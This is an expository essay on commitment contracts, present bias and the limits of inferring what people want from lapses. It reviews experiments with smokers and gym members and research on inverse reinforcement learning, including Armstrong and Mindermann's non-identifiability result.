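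Something like this seems to have happened in a savings experiment that the economist Anett John describes in *When Commitment Fails*. She offered low-income people an account for which they chose a savings plan and a penalty for abandoning it. Average bank savings rose a good deal, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low. People who seemed fully aware of their bias were more cautious about committing and better at choosing contracts they would keep.

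Among the Philippine smokers who signed the contract, 66% failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. They had deposited 277 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. Such small deposits may have been too weak a commitment, but smokers who had already relapsed also had good reason to stop depositing. Before signing, 74% of the signers had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. Signing thus seems to go with optimism as well as self-knowledge.

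### More gym and less gym

Carrera and colleagues offered gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in four weeks. About 49% took the second offer, which could never pay more than the first. On a separate page, members could choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went 11 times or fewer, and 31% took the conditional offer.

Of the members who accepted the contract for more gym visits, 43% also accepted the one for fewer, and people who took either contract were more likely than average to take the other. One member might want a push towards the gym and another a push away from it, perhaps because he goes there to avoid his thesis, but it is hard to see why anyone would want both. The members don't seem to have misread the offers, since only 3.5% of them failed an attention check. Those who expected to make many visits also correctly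 thought they were more likely to succeed under the contract for more visits and to fail under the one for fewer.

Carrera and colleagues suggest that some people misjudged what the contracts were worth and that others felt some pressure to say yes. When few people want an offer, mistakes in a yes-or-no choice raise the number who accept it. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly 10% of the time, 14% will sign.

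The study also tested whether contracts appeal to people who know their own weakness. In its later waves, a random half of the members saw a record of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated how often they would go. These members lowered their forecasts, but they became 8 percentage points less likely to accept a contract for more visits. This makes sense if they now thought they might miss the target and lose $80.

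It worked better to ask members how much a bonus for each visit would be worth to them. With a bonus of $1, members expected to go 12.9 times and earn $12.92, but they valued the offer at an average of $18.30. Some of the difference was probably a liking for any bonus at all, since even members who didn't expect the $1 bonus to increase their visits overvalued it. Leaving out that bonus, Carrera and colleagues estimate that members would pay $1.78 for each extra visit they could get their later selves to make. Members who had seen their records put a higher value on being pushed. Many members therefore did have a conflict, but the contracts were a poor way to identify them.

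### What the buyer wanted

If someone spends her own money on a restriction that brings no other benefit, and she understands the terms, we can reasonably conclude that she wanted to control what she would do later. Paying for the restriction is stronger evidence of conflict than changing a plan, because a consistent person might change her plan after learning something new, but that wouldn't explain why she would pay to remove an option.

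Paying for commitment doesn't show that the smoker was right to want it. Contracts bind only future actions, so only the earlier self can use one to constrain the later self. On the twelfth evening, the smoker might gladly pay to cancel the promise she made at New Year, but she can't buy a way to have prevented herself from making it. If we decided which self was right by counting purchases of commitment, we would nearly always favour the earlier one.

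The earlier self can also be wrong by its own standards. Carrera and colleagues estimated that, judged by their own long-run preferences, members who took the contract for 12 or more visits lost the equivalent of $18.69 each on average. About a third of them missed the target and forfeited the $80. Others put off their visits and had to crowd them in at the end.

It would help to know what the later self thinks once it is free to choose. In the first year of the locked savings accounts, 110 reached the date their owners had set, and the owners of all but one left the money in for another term. Because they could have withdrawn it, this is some evidence that they still agreed with their decision to lock it up, though people also leave money in place because they haven't got round to moving it. The results for the smokers who passed the surprise test are harder to interpret. They were abstaining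 with no deposit at stake, but after months without cigarettes their cravings had probably faded, so we don't know what they would have said during a strong craving in the second week.

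## What does a learning algorithm conclude from a lapse?

An economist can offer the smoker a contract and see whether she signs it, but an algorithm that learns from records of past behaviour usually has only what she did. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inferred from her 30 evenings that she wants to smoke, because its behavioural model allowed for random mistakes but not for temptation. Since 2016, several researchers have tried adding temptation to the model.

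### Donuts on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues imagined a woman called Alice looking for lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but ends up in a donut store on the way. Whatever she wanted, she could have done better. If she wanted donuts, the other branch was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

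Their model uses softmax choice, but the value of an action depends on a delay d, which is how far in the future the agent is imagining itself:

P(action) ∝ exp(α × value of the action at delay d)

value at delay d = U/(1 + kd) + expected value of the next action at delay d + 1

U is the action's immediate utility. The delay d is 0 when the agent acts. Larger delays matter only when it thinks ahead, which requires it to predict its own next action. The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in the line of the program that makes this prediction. The naive agent uses delay d + 1, as if its later self will rank the options the way it does now. The sophisticated agent uses delay 0, which is how its later self will choose.

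Suppose k is 1 per step. Donuts bring 8 units of enjoyment on arrival and 6 units of regret one step later. The café brings 3 units of enjoyment on arrival and 6 more one step later.

| Option | Value from the start | Value at the second donut shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| First donut shop, 3 steps away | 0.80 | |
| Second donut shop, 4 steps away | 0.60 | 5.00 |
| Café by the short route, 6 steps away | 1.18 | 2.50 |
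| Café by a detour, 8 steps away | 0.93 | |

Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café by the short route and gives in at the donut shop's door. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that the short route would end in donuts, which she values at only 0.60 when choosing a route, so she takes the detour and eats at the café.

### From a route to a preference

To infer what Alice wants, the algorithm applies Bayesian IRL to this model. It compares many possible agents, which differ in their utilities, beliefs about which shops are open, k, α and type (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting). It computes a joint probability distribution over these properties, so it can infer that Alice likes the café if she is naive without establishing that she is.

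If the algorithm is given that Alice has accurate beliefs and that the two donut shops are equally good, it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, the café must be good enough for her to set out for it but not good enough to keep her from stopping for donuts. With the other numbers in the table fixed, the café's later benefit would have to be between about 3 and 16. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she was heading there without knowing it was closed, and settled for the café.

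The same reasoning helps with the smoker. In the earlier example, a cigarette is worth 6 to her, abstaining brings a benefit worth 10 four weeks later, and k is 0.2 per week. On the evening itself, she values that benefit at 5.56. With α at 5, she would smoke on 90% of evenings, which is what she does. But so would a woman who doesn't discount at all and for whom abstaining is worth only 5.56, so the 30 evenings are equally consistent with both. Buying the programme helps distinguish them if we treat it as choosing to abstain eleven days ahead. The hyperbolic smoker would make that choice with a probability of 69%, and the other woman with a probability of 10%. If the data include the purchase, it multiplies the odds in favour of the hyperbolic smoker by about seven.

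### Twenty-seven judges out of fifty

In a third example, Evans and colleagues gave the algorithm three lunches by the same person, who ate donuts twice and went to the café once. Their model inferred a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the person preferred the café. On the café visit, the person took Beth's detour, which makes sense for someone avoiding temptation but not for someone who simply likes donuts. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise. The probability of a café preference rose further above 0.59 as Evans and colleagues made high noise less likely in the prior.

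They then asked 50 people to judge the same lunches, and 27 (54%) thought the person preferred the café. This shows that people don't simply count lunches, but chance could easily produce such a close split, so it doesn't show that most people would side with the café. Other judges explained single routes. When 120 people had seen earlier trips to the café and knew that the walker's beliefs were accurate, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. When judges knew less, they more often suggested that the walker hadn't known about a shop or liked one donut shop better than the other. The model also gave these explanations more weight than temptation, which works only for a limited range of utilities.

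This was a toy problem, with one small grid and at most three lunches. The researchers had drawn the routes themselves, so there were no real preferences to check the algorithm's conclusions against. They compared its conclusions with human opinion instead, and wrote that they had "only taken a first step".

### Donuts against kale

Alice's later self replaces her earlier one. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, instead used two systems that exist at the same time, much like the dual-self model. System 1 wants quick rewards, while system 2 thinks about goals such as a diet and makes the final choice. It picks the option with the highest

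system 2's reward − ψ × (system 1's reward from its favourite option − system 1's reward from this option)

The second term is the cost of overriding system 1. It has the same form as Fudenberg and Levine's cost of self-control, with ψ in place of λ. Suppose a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and a kale smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. Choosing the donut needs no override, so it scores −1. Kale scores 1 − ψ, so the person chooses it if ψ is at most 2.

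Now suppose the person is ordering a snack for tomorrow. System 2 multiplies tomorrow's rewards by its discount factor γ₂, and system 1 multiplies them by a smaller one, γ₁. Kale scores γ₂ − ψγ₁ and the donut scores −γ₂, so the person orders kale if

ψ ≤ 2γ₂/γ₁

With γ₂ at 0.99 and γ₁ at 0.6, the limit is 3.3. Someone whose ψ is 3 will eat a donut today but order kale for tomorrow, because system 1 discounts tomorrow's meal more steeply than system 2 does.

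Peysakhovich put a donut and a kale smoothie on a grid and simulated people with a ψ of 5. By the same arithmetic, such a person would choose the donut if both were one step away, but the kale if both were two steps away, where the limit is about 5.4. The simulated people often walked around the donut to reach the kale, and their distance from the donut depended on what system 1 expected. If system 1 expected to get the donut, system 2 had to override it repeatedly, and the person stayed well away from the donut. If system 1 knew that the person would walk past, the person passed one step from the donut.

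Peysakhovich then gave IRL algorithms 50 simulated walks from every starting square, along with the correct discount factors. Ordinary IRL inferred that the person liked donuts, because people who started near the donut ate it. An assistant that relied on this inference might keep bringing donuts. If the only alternative were to eat nothing, which is worth 0 to both systems, anyone with a ψ above 1 would eat the donuts, so the assistant would have no evidence that it was doing harm by system 2's standards.

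When the algorithm used the correct two-system model, it inferred that only system 1 liked donuts. But one of the wrong two-system models did no better than ordinary IRL, because it assumed that system 1 expected to get the donut when the simulated person's system 1 did not. With the opposite mistake, the algorithm still ranked the rewards correctly. Even with the correct model, the algorithm recovered only two sets of rewards, one for each system. Peysakhovich assumed that system 2's rewards were the person's true goals, which the data didn't establish.

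### When a bias gives people away

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. A rational person may do the same thing for many reasons, while a biased person's behaviour may depend more on how much they want something.

Suppose a cigarette is worth 6 to a smoker, and the benefit of abstaining is equally likely to be worth 7, 9, 11 or 13. A smoker who doesn't discount abstains in all four cases, so an observer learns nothing about the benefit's value. A smoker with a k of 0.2 per week, who must wait four weeks for the benefit, smokes if it is worth 7 or 9 and abstains if it is worth 11 or 13. An observer who knows k can therefore rule out two of the four values after seeing one choice.

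Chan and colleagues measured this with mutual information, the amount by which seeing someone's behaviour reduces uncertainty about their rewards:

information = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after

"Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference" proves that in some cases rational behaviour reveals nothing about a person's rewards, while some biased behaviour reveals everything. The paper also simulates eight kinds of departure from rationality in small random environments. With enough data, seven of them, at some strength, made the rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

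One driving simulation varied how many steps ahead a driver looked. The algorithm had to infer which of four possible sets of rewards the driver had, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. When the driver looked seven steps ahead, all four sets led to much the same manoeuvre, and the algorithm typically gave the right one a probability of only 25%. When the driver looked three steps ahead, that probability was typically 50%, because drivers who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake.

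All this requires the algorithm to have the right model of how the person chooses. When Chan and colleagues had it assume softmax but the simulated person had a systematic bias, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. Likewise, in the smoker's case, an algorithm that began with even odds would have been less accurate after seeing her 30 evenings than before.

An approximate model may be good enough, though. In many of their simulations, getting the type of bias right helped greatly even when its strength was wrong. With any k above 0.02 per week, the algorithm infers that the smoker values the benefit more than the cigarette. If it assumes a k of 0.1 when the true value is 0.2, it estimates the benefit at 7.8 instead of 10 but still ranks abstaining first.

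### Which bias?

An algorithm that assumes the wrong type of bias can reach absurd conclusions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An algorithm that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

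Researchers can also find a bias that isn't there. In a common experiment, people choose repeatedly between two options and learn from the results. Psychologists often fit a model in which the weight given to new results stays constant over time, and find that people learn more from good news than from bad. *Bias or Optimality* (2025) fitted this model to a simulated learner that followed Bayes' rule exactly, and the same biases appeared. A Bayesian learner gives each new result less weight as evidence builds up, which the fitted model can only represent as a bias.

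Because choosing a bias is so risky, an algorithm might instead learn it from examples. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated agents with known rewards, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, to learn how the agents planned and then infer unknown rewards. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network approximated exact planning poorly, and the resulting errors outweighed the gain.

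In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) got much better results by leaving out the planning. They trained a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, and on the test Shah and colleagues had used, it came close to the best possible score for all six kinds of simulated agent. In another test, with a simulated robot arm, gestures that only reached towards the goal were enough for the network to learn that someone wanted an object picked up and moved.

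The examples are hard to get. For the comparison with Shah and colleagues, the network could learn from 5,000 pairs of behaviour and known rewards. Nobody has a similar record of smokers' true preferences, and collecting one would mean solving the original problem for each smoker. The method also returns an average when behaviour is ambiguous. If half of all people who smoke nine evenings in ten want to quit, and the other half want just as strongly to keep smoking, it will infer that each of them is indifferent, which is wrong for both groups.

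### Finding the curve instead of the reward

An observer who already knows an agent's rewards can try to infer its discount function. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, do this from the moment when the agent switches from one action to another, because the two actions must then be worth the same to it.

Suppose the smoker's rankings cross exactly one week before the cigarette. If we know that the cigarette is worth 6 and the benefit, four weeks after it, is worth 10, then

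6/(1 + k) = 10/(1 + 5k), so k = 0.2

If the benefit were worth 8, the same crossing would give a k of about 0.09. We can therefore infer the curve from the time of the switch only if we know the rewards. Similarly, Evans and colleagues could infer rewards from a route more easily once they had fixed the curve.

Schultheis and colleagues tested their method on two simulated problems, one of which was whether to spend or invest income. But their agents discount because of an uncertain hazard, as in Sozou's explanation of hyperbolic discounting, and they learn as time passes without it occurring. They spend at first and later switch to investing. This is the opposite of the smoker's reversal, and it isn't a lapse, because such an agent could have planned the switch from the start.

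### Tests on real people

So far, the algorithms have learned from simulated agents or invented routes. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers rely on these because an experimenter can't give a person a chosen bias and has no independent record of the person's rewards to check the algorithm's inferences against. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this, because the same biases may affect what they say.

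*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) inferred biases in the attention of simulated drivers in real road scenes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who drove along a simulated highway. Its algorithm inferred how far ahead people looked and allowed this to change with the situation.

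| How often each method predicted the next action | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| IRL with varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The algorithms made these predictions for episodes they hadn't trained on. Adding limited foresight clearly improved IRL's predictions. But a program that copied people without inferring any reward predicted their behavior even better, so an inferred reward can't be correct just because it predicts behavior accurately.

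Kim and colleagues checked the inferred foresight against questionnaires. More anxious pedestrians had foresight that varied less between situations, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer significant after controlling for how well they scored. The more impulsive drivers were, the further ahead they looked near another car relative to elsewhere. Among pedestrians this relation was reversed and not significant. These results are some evidence that the measure picks up differences between people, but it isn't yet very dependable.

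Crossing a road also differs from trying to quit smoking. The participants had no earlier plan to lapse from. The algorithm also had only one way of behaving to infer, whereas a smoker's behaviour may change as she learns what quitting is like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumes that a person's way of choosing stays fixed.

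### Asking a language model

Developers of chatbots face a version of the same problem. They train a reward model on people's choices between two answers, usually assuming softmax with a single α for everyone. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to estimate the probability D that each choice reflects a bias, and then set

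α = 1/(1 + exp(−s × (θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and s sets how sharply α falls once D passes it. A choice that looks biased gets an α near 0 and counts for very little.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and s is 10, and the language model gives each of the smoker's cigarettes an 80% chance of reflecting a bias and each abstention no chance. Then α is about 0.05 on the evenings she smokes and about 1 on the evenings she abstains. Starting from even odds, her 27 cigarettes and three abstentions now favour wanting to quit by about 5 to 1. If the language model instead gives each cigarette a 50% chance of reflecting a bias, the same evenings favour wanting to smoke by about 37,000 to 1. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the language model's estimate of bias determines which preference the algorithm infers.

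Horter and colleagues could check their results because their questions had right answers. In one, people read about an outspoken woman called Linda and tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although this is impossible. The researchers simulated labels that usually favoured the biased answer, and their method still produced a model that chose the correct answer more often than a model trained the ordinary way. We have no such answers for checking what a model concludes about a smoker's preferences.

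A language model could also serve as the behavioural model itself. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts people's next choices well when it is given their earlier ones, but it does worse when it has to generate a whole series of choices itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that in some runs it failed to adapt at all after the better option became the worse one, whereas people switch after a few trials. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur provides no mechanism behind the choices it predicts. So even if Centaur correctly predicted that the smoker would light up tonight, it wouldn't give us the behavioural model we need to infer her rewards.

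In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o, which is now old, with a large set of real decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. People seem to make the same mistake about each other. This is a problem for the test that Evans and colleagues used, because an algorithm that agrees with human judges may share their mistakes.

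Newer models may predict people better, and some language models can describe hyperbolic discounting. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a chatbot chose between sums of money at different dates, then wrote that it had used "a model of common human decision-making" and cited Laibson. That may not be how it reached its answer. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites Goli and Singh's finding that language models' choices between earlier and later rewards shift with the wording of the question. If an algorithm relied on a language model to interpret the smoker's evenings, rewording the question could change what it concluded she wanted.

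## Can enough data settle what a lapsing person wants?

An algorithm might do better with a record longer than thirty evenings. Large records have worked well for some preferences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and scenery, and so improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But some questions about people who lapse would stay open however long the record was. Economists found this when they tried to measure present bias from deadlines, and for IRL it is true even when we know exactly how the person discounts.

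### Two women at the gym

Suppose we know that a woman is a naive hyperbolic discounter who chooses by softmax. Her choices then depend only on the differences between the values of her options. If exercising and going home both became 5 units better, she would still choose each as often as before. Skalse and Abate proved that, for naive and sophisticated agents, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when, in every situation, switching from one to the other changes the value of all the options by the same amount.

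The shift doesn't change which option has the highest value, but these values already include her discounting. An observer who thinks the discounting is a bias has to recalculate the values without it to find out what would be best for her, and the best option may then differ between the two reward functions.

We can see this in the earlier gym example, where the discount function is 1/(1+t). Clara has the rewards from that example. Dora likes owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from exercising. Going home is worth 0 to both.

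| | Clara | Dora |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit one step after exercising | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, before she buys | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once she is a member | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising without discounting | 14 | −1 |

With α at 1, Clara and Dora each buy a membership 73% of the time and, once they have it, exercise 27% of the time, so no amount of watching would tell them apart. Yet without discounting, exercising is worth 14 to Clara, so a friend should push her to go to the gym but leave Dora alone. The observer can't even tell whether going home is a lapse, because Clara meant to exercise when she bought her membership, while Dora meant to go home all along.

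Skalse and Abate proved that the difficulty in the gym example arises in almost any decision problem that ends after a limited number of steps and in which actions affect what happens next. The only other condition is that the person's discounting over one step differs from the discounting the observer wants to use instead. Then, whatever the person's true rewards are, some other reward function produces the same behaviour but implies a different best course of action. This also holds for resolute agents.

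The proof moves rewards from one step to another. Suppose we add 5 units to one reward and subtract 10 from the reward that always follows it at the next step. The total value stays the same for someone who gives the next step half weight, but someone who weighs both steps equally is 5 units worse off.

This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that a known bias can make a person easier to learn from, because their observer had only to choose among a limited set of reward functions. In one of their examples, a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the rewards on either side of it, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including very odd ones. Most of us would bet that a woman who joins a gym and doesn't go is a Clara, because we know that exercise is good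 for people, which we didn't learn from her behaviour.

### A slower gym

An observer who knows the discount function can learn more by changing the situation. Suppose both women join a gym where the benefit comes two steps after exercising instead of one. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/3 = −6 to Clara, so she exercises about once in 400 chances. Dora had no benefit to wait for, so she still exercises 27% of the time. The observer can also calculate that Clara's benefit is worth 30, because reducing its weight from 1/2 to 1/3 made exercising 5 units worse for her.

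Rawat and Rust cite a general result of this kind by Cao and colleagues, who proved that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine an agent's rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes exponential discounting, but the slower gym shows that the method can also work with hyperbolic discounting if we know the shape of the curve.

We also assumed that going home was worth nothing. Some such assumption is usually necessary, because there are more rewards to infer than observations. Suppose a smoker has either a pack in the drawer or none in the house, and can take two actions in each situation. That makes four rewards, but her behaviour gives us only two probabilities, one for each situation. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong one can fit the behaviour perfectly and still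 give the wrong rewards and the wrong predictions about new situations.

Sometimes an observer doesn't need to know the rewards exactly. If the benefit of exercise is g, any woman who behaves like Clara and Dora at the original gym must have a reward of −1 − g/2 for exercising. Without discounting, exercising is worth g/2 − 1 to her, which is positive only if g is above 2. But buying the membership is worthwhile for her whatever g is, as long as she makes the best use of it. So a friend who knows only how she behaves can safely encourage her to join, even though he can't tell whether to encourage her to exercise. Rawat and Rust describe economists who look for questions like this one, whose answer is the same under every reward function that fits the data.

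### Three explanations of a donut

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the person's bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They imagined an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. They proved that even this observer can't rule out any reward function.

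For the proof, let π be the person's behaviour and R any reward function. If a behavioural model p ignores its input and always returns π, then p(R) = π, so R fits the behaviour perfectly.

Take a dieter who orders a salad for the next day and then eats a donut instead. Armstrong and Mindermann give three simple explanations that would fit everything he ever does:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
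|---|---|
| Nothing at all | He follows a fixed routine that has nothing to do with what he wants |
| To do exactly what he does at each moment | He always picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To do anything except what he does | He always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

If a person always wants what he chooses, then he wanted the salad when he ordered it and the donut when he ate it, and none of his choices was ever a mistake. This is the preference reading taken to its extreme. Rawat and Rust give a version for softmax that sets each action's reward equal to the logarithm of its probability. If a smoker smokes nine evenings in ten, smoking gets a reward of −0.1 and abstaining gets −2.3. With α at 1, these rewards reproduce her behaviour exactly, but only because we calculated them from it.

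Watching a dieter at more gyms, including one where he has to wait, wouldn't settle what he wants if we knew nothing about his biases. Everything he did would fit the hypothesis that he follows a fixed routine whatever his preferences are, and it would also fit the hypothesis that he wants to do whatever he does. If we knew how two people were biased, we could learn about their preferences by comparing how they responded to a delay. But if the bias could be anything, we could explain any response under any preference by choosing a suitable bias.

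A friend trying to help also has no safe choice. Suppose he must either bring the dieter donuts or keep them away, and the wrong choice would leave the dieter 10 units worse off. If the dieter's behaviour is equally compatible with wanting the donuts and wanting them kept away, the best guarantee the friend can give is an average loss of 5, which he gets by tossing a coin. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for any policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

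*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) has a similar result for records of a person's life. Suppose two worlds would produce the same record, but the person prefers a different action in each. A method that uses only the record chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds, so its probabilities of being right in the two worlds add up to at most one. It will therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, however long the record is.

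### Is the sensible explanation the simplest?

Nobody believes any of the three explanations of the donut. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that an algorithm can't reject them by preferring simpler theories, the way scientists reject strange theories that fit the data.

One way to measure the simplicity of an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the sensible explanation is that the dieter wants to lose weight but is biased towards the present. A program that produces this explanation has everything needed to work out what he does. A few extra lines could work out his behaviour, discard the original explanation and output only the behaviour, with a note that he wants nothing. So the shortest program for this silly explanation can't be much longer than the shortest one for the sensible explanation.

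Even a small difference in length could matter, because under the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. Ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If the sensible explanation were the shortest way of generating the dieter's behaviour, the algorithm would find it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible explanation to be noticeably longer than the silly ones, which they argue for but don't prove. They point out that it would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to include answers to disputed questions about rationality. People have looked for a simple way of separating wants from errors for thousands of years without finding one.

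These arguments are weaker than the proof. A sensible explanation of the behaviour may be very long, but so may any program that generates it, because the behaviour came from a brain. Physicists haven't found a complete theory either, and few people conclude that they should stop preferring simple theories. The conjecture is still probably right. The shortest program for the dieter's behaviour might well describe neurons and hormones, without any part that represents what he wants. An algorithm that had to divide that program into wants and errors would choose the division that needed the least extra code, and a division in which he wants nothing needs hardly any.

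Simplicity is even less help in deciding between an explanation and its opposite. If the dieter wants to be thin and sometimes fails, his behaviour also fits a man who wants to be fat and is very bad at it. We can turn the first explanation into the second by reversing the sign of every reward and having him minimise the total instead of maximising it, so the programs for the two explanations are almost equally long. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures of simplicity that count a program's running time, and found that these don't remove the problem.

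An engineer could ban the three explanations by hand, but similar ones would remain, such as that the man wants nothing on weekdays and, at weekends, wants to do whatever he does. Better predictions wouldn't help either, because all of these explanations predict the same behaviour. *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts two reasons for treating someone as having desires: to predict what they will do, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended, and to satisfy their preferences, which requires knowing what those preferences are.

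Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs normative assumptions to infer people's preferences. These are premises about what people want or what counts as an error, and the algorithm can't get them from behaviour alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They still hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

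### Judging each other's errors

People seem to solve this problem every day. If a man puts salt in his coffee and makes a face, everyone at the table concludes that he meant to use sugar. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about each other's mistakes. They infer that people share normative assumptions not learned from observation alone, since the proof applies to human observers as much as to algorithms.

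An algorithm could adopt those assumptions if we knew what they were, but people agree less about harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Lapses seem to be among the harder cases. For example, when Evans and colleagues asked people to judge three lunches, the answers split almost evenly over whether the diner preferred the café, so an algorithm that copied human judgement perfectly would give similarly divided answers.

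### Tasks with known rewards

If we know what someone is trying to achieve in one task, we can identify their mistakes there and then allow for the same mistakes elsewhere. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that took the first step. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. They could then infer from the serves what the players believed about their chances.

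Beliefs are also hard to infer when the reward is unknown. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an agent's behaviour only partly determines its model of the world, though it may still be possible to narrow down what the agent might do in a new situation. A smoker who thinks one more cigarette is harmless may act just like one who knows it is harmful and doesn't care.

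Shah and colleagues tried to take both steps with the simulated agents described earlier, which moved around small grids in search of rewards. Each agent planned the same way on every grid. In one version, the algorithm was given the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 examples and had to infer the rest. In another, it was given no rewards but started from the assumption that the agents were close to rational. In a third, it had neither the rewards nor that assumption. The table gives the reward someone would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

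| How the algorithm interpreted behaviour | All agents | Noisy naive agents | Noisy sophisticated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0 | 52.8 | 51.5 |
| Assumed softmax | 79.7 | 77.3 | 74.5 |
| Learned the bias from known rewards | 89.5 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Learned the bias, starting from near-rationality | 86.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Learned the bias with neither advantage | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

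The last row is roughly what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Without known rewards or an assumption that the agents were fairly rational, the algorithm learned almost nothing from 8,000 examples about what the agents wanted. With known rewards, it did very well on the noisy hyperbolic discounters, but its approximate planning limited its performance on other agents. For example, it scored 86.9 on a perfectly rational agent, while an algorithm with an exact model of the agent's planning scored 98.1. Schwarzer and colleagues' more accurate method also needs examples with known rewards.

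It is less clear that this would work for people. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks, since people may have different biases in different areas of life. In the experiment with Greek letters, for instance, present bias about work didn't predict present bias about money. We often know what people want in a game played for money, but we may learn little about the smoker's smoking from her mistakes in such a game.

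Someone also has to decide which rewards are known. Assuming that a tennis professional wants to win is reasonable, but even that is a normative assumption, and it is much less reasonable for a father playing against his six-year-old.

Another assumption is that people improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss from not having followed the best policy shrinks towards zero over time. An observer of such a learner can infer the preferred action in each situation, but in general nothing about how the other actions compare. If the learner follows softmax instead, the observer can also estimate the rewards, with an error that depends on how often the learner has been in each situation.

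If the smoker is assumed to be a no-regret learner, it follows that she prefers smoking, because she has had years of practice and still smokes nine evenings in ten. Anyone who thinks she wants to quit would consider this conclusion wrong. The assumption rules out the possibility that she keeps giving in to a temptation against her own preference, however often she meets it.

### Looking inside the head

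Two people who act alike may decide in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house that only one hand could beat. Her opponent has been betting as if he has that hand, and she calls. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be in love with him, believe from his confidence that he has the winning cards, and want to flatter him by letting him win.

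We might find out what a poker player wants if we could read the procedure she follows. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, that suggests she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from her opponent's manner and calls when the chance is below a half, that suggests she wants him to win. But this works only if we know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the neurons in a brain as a programmer can label the variables in a program.

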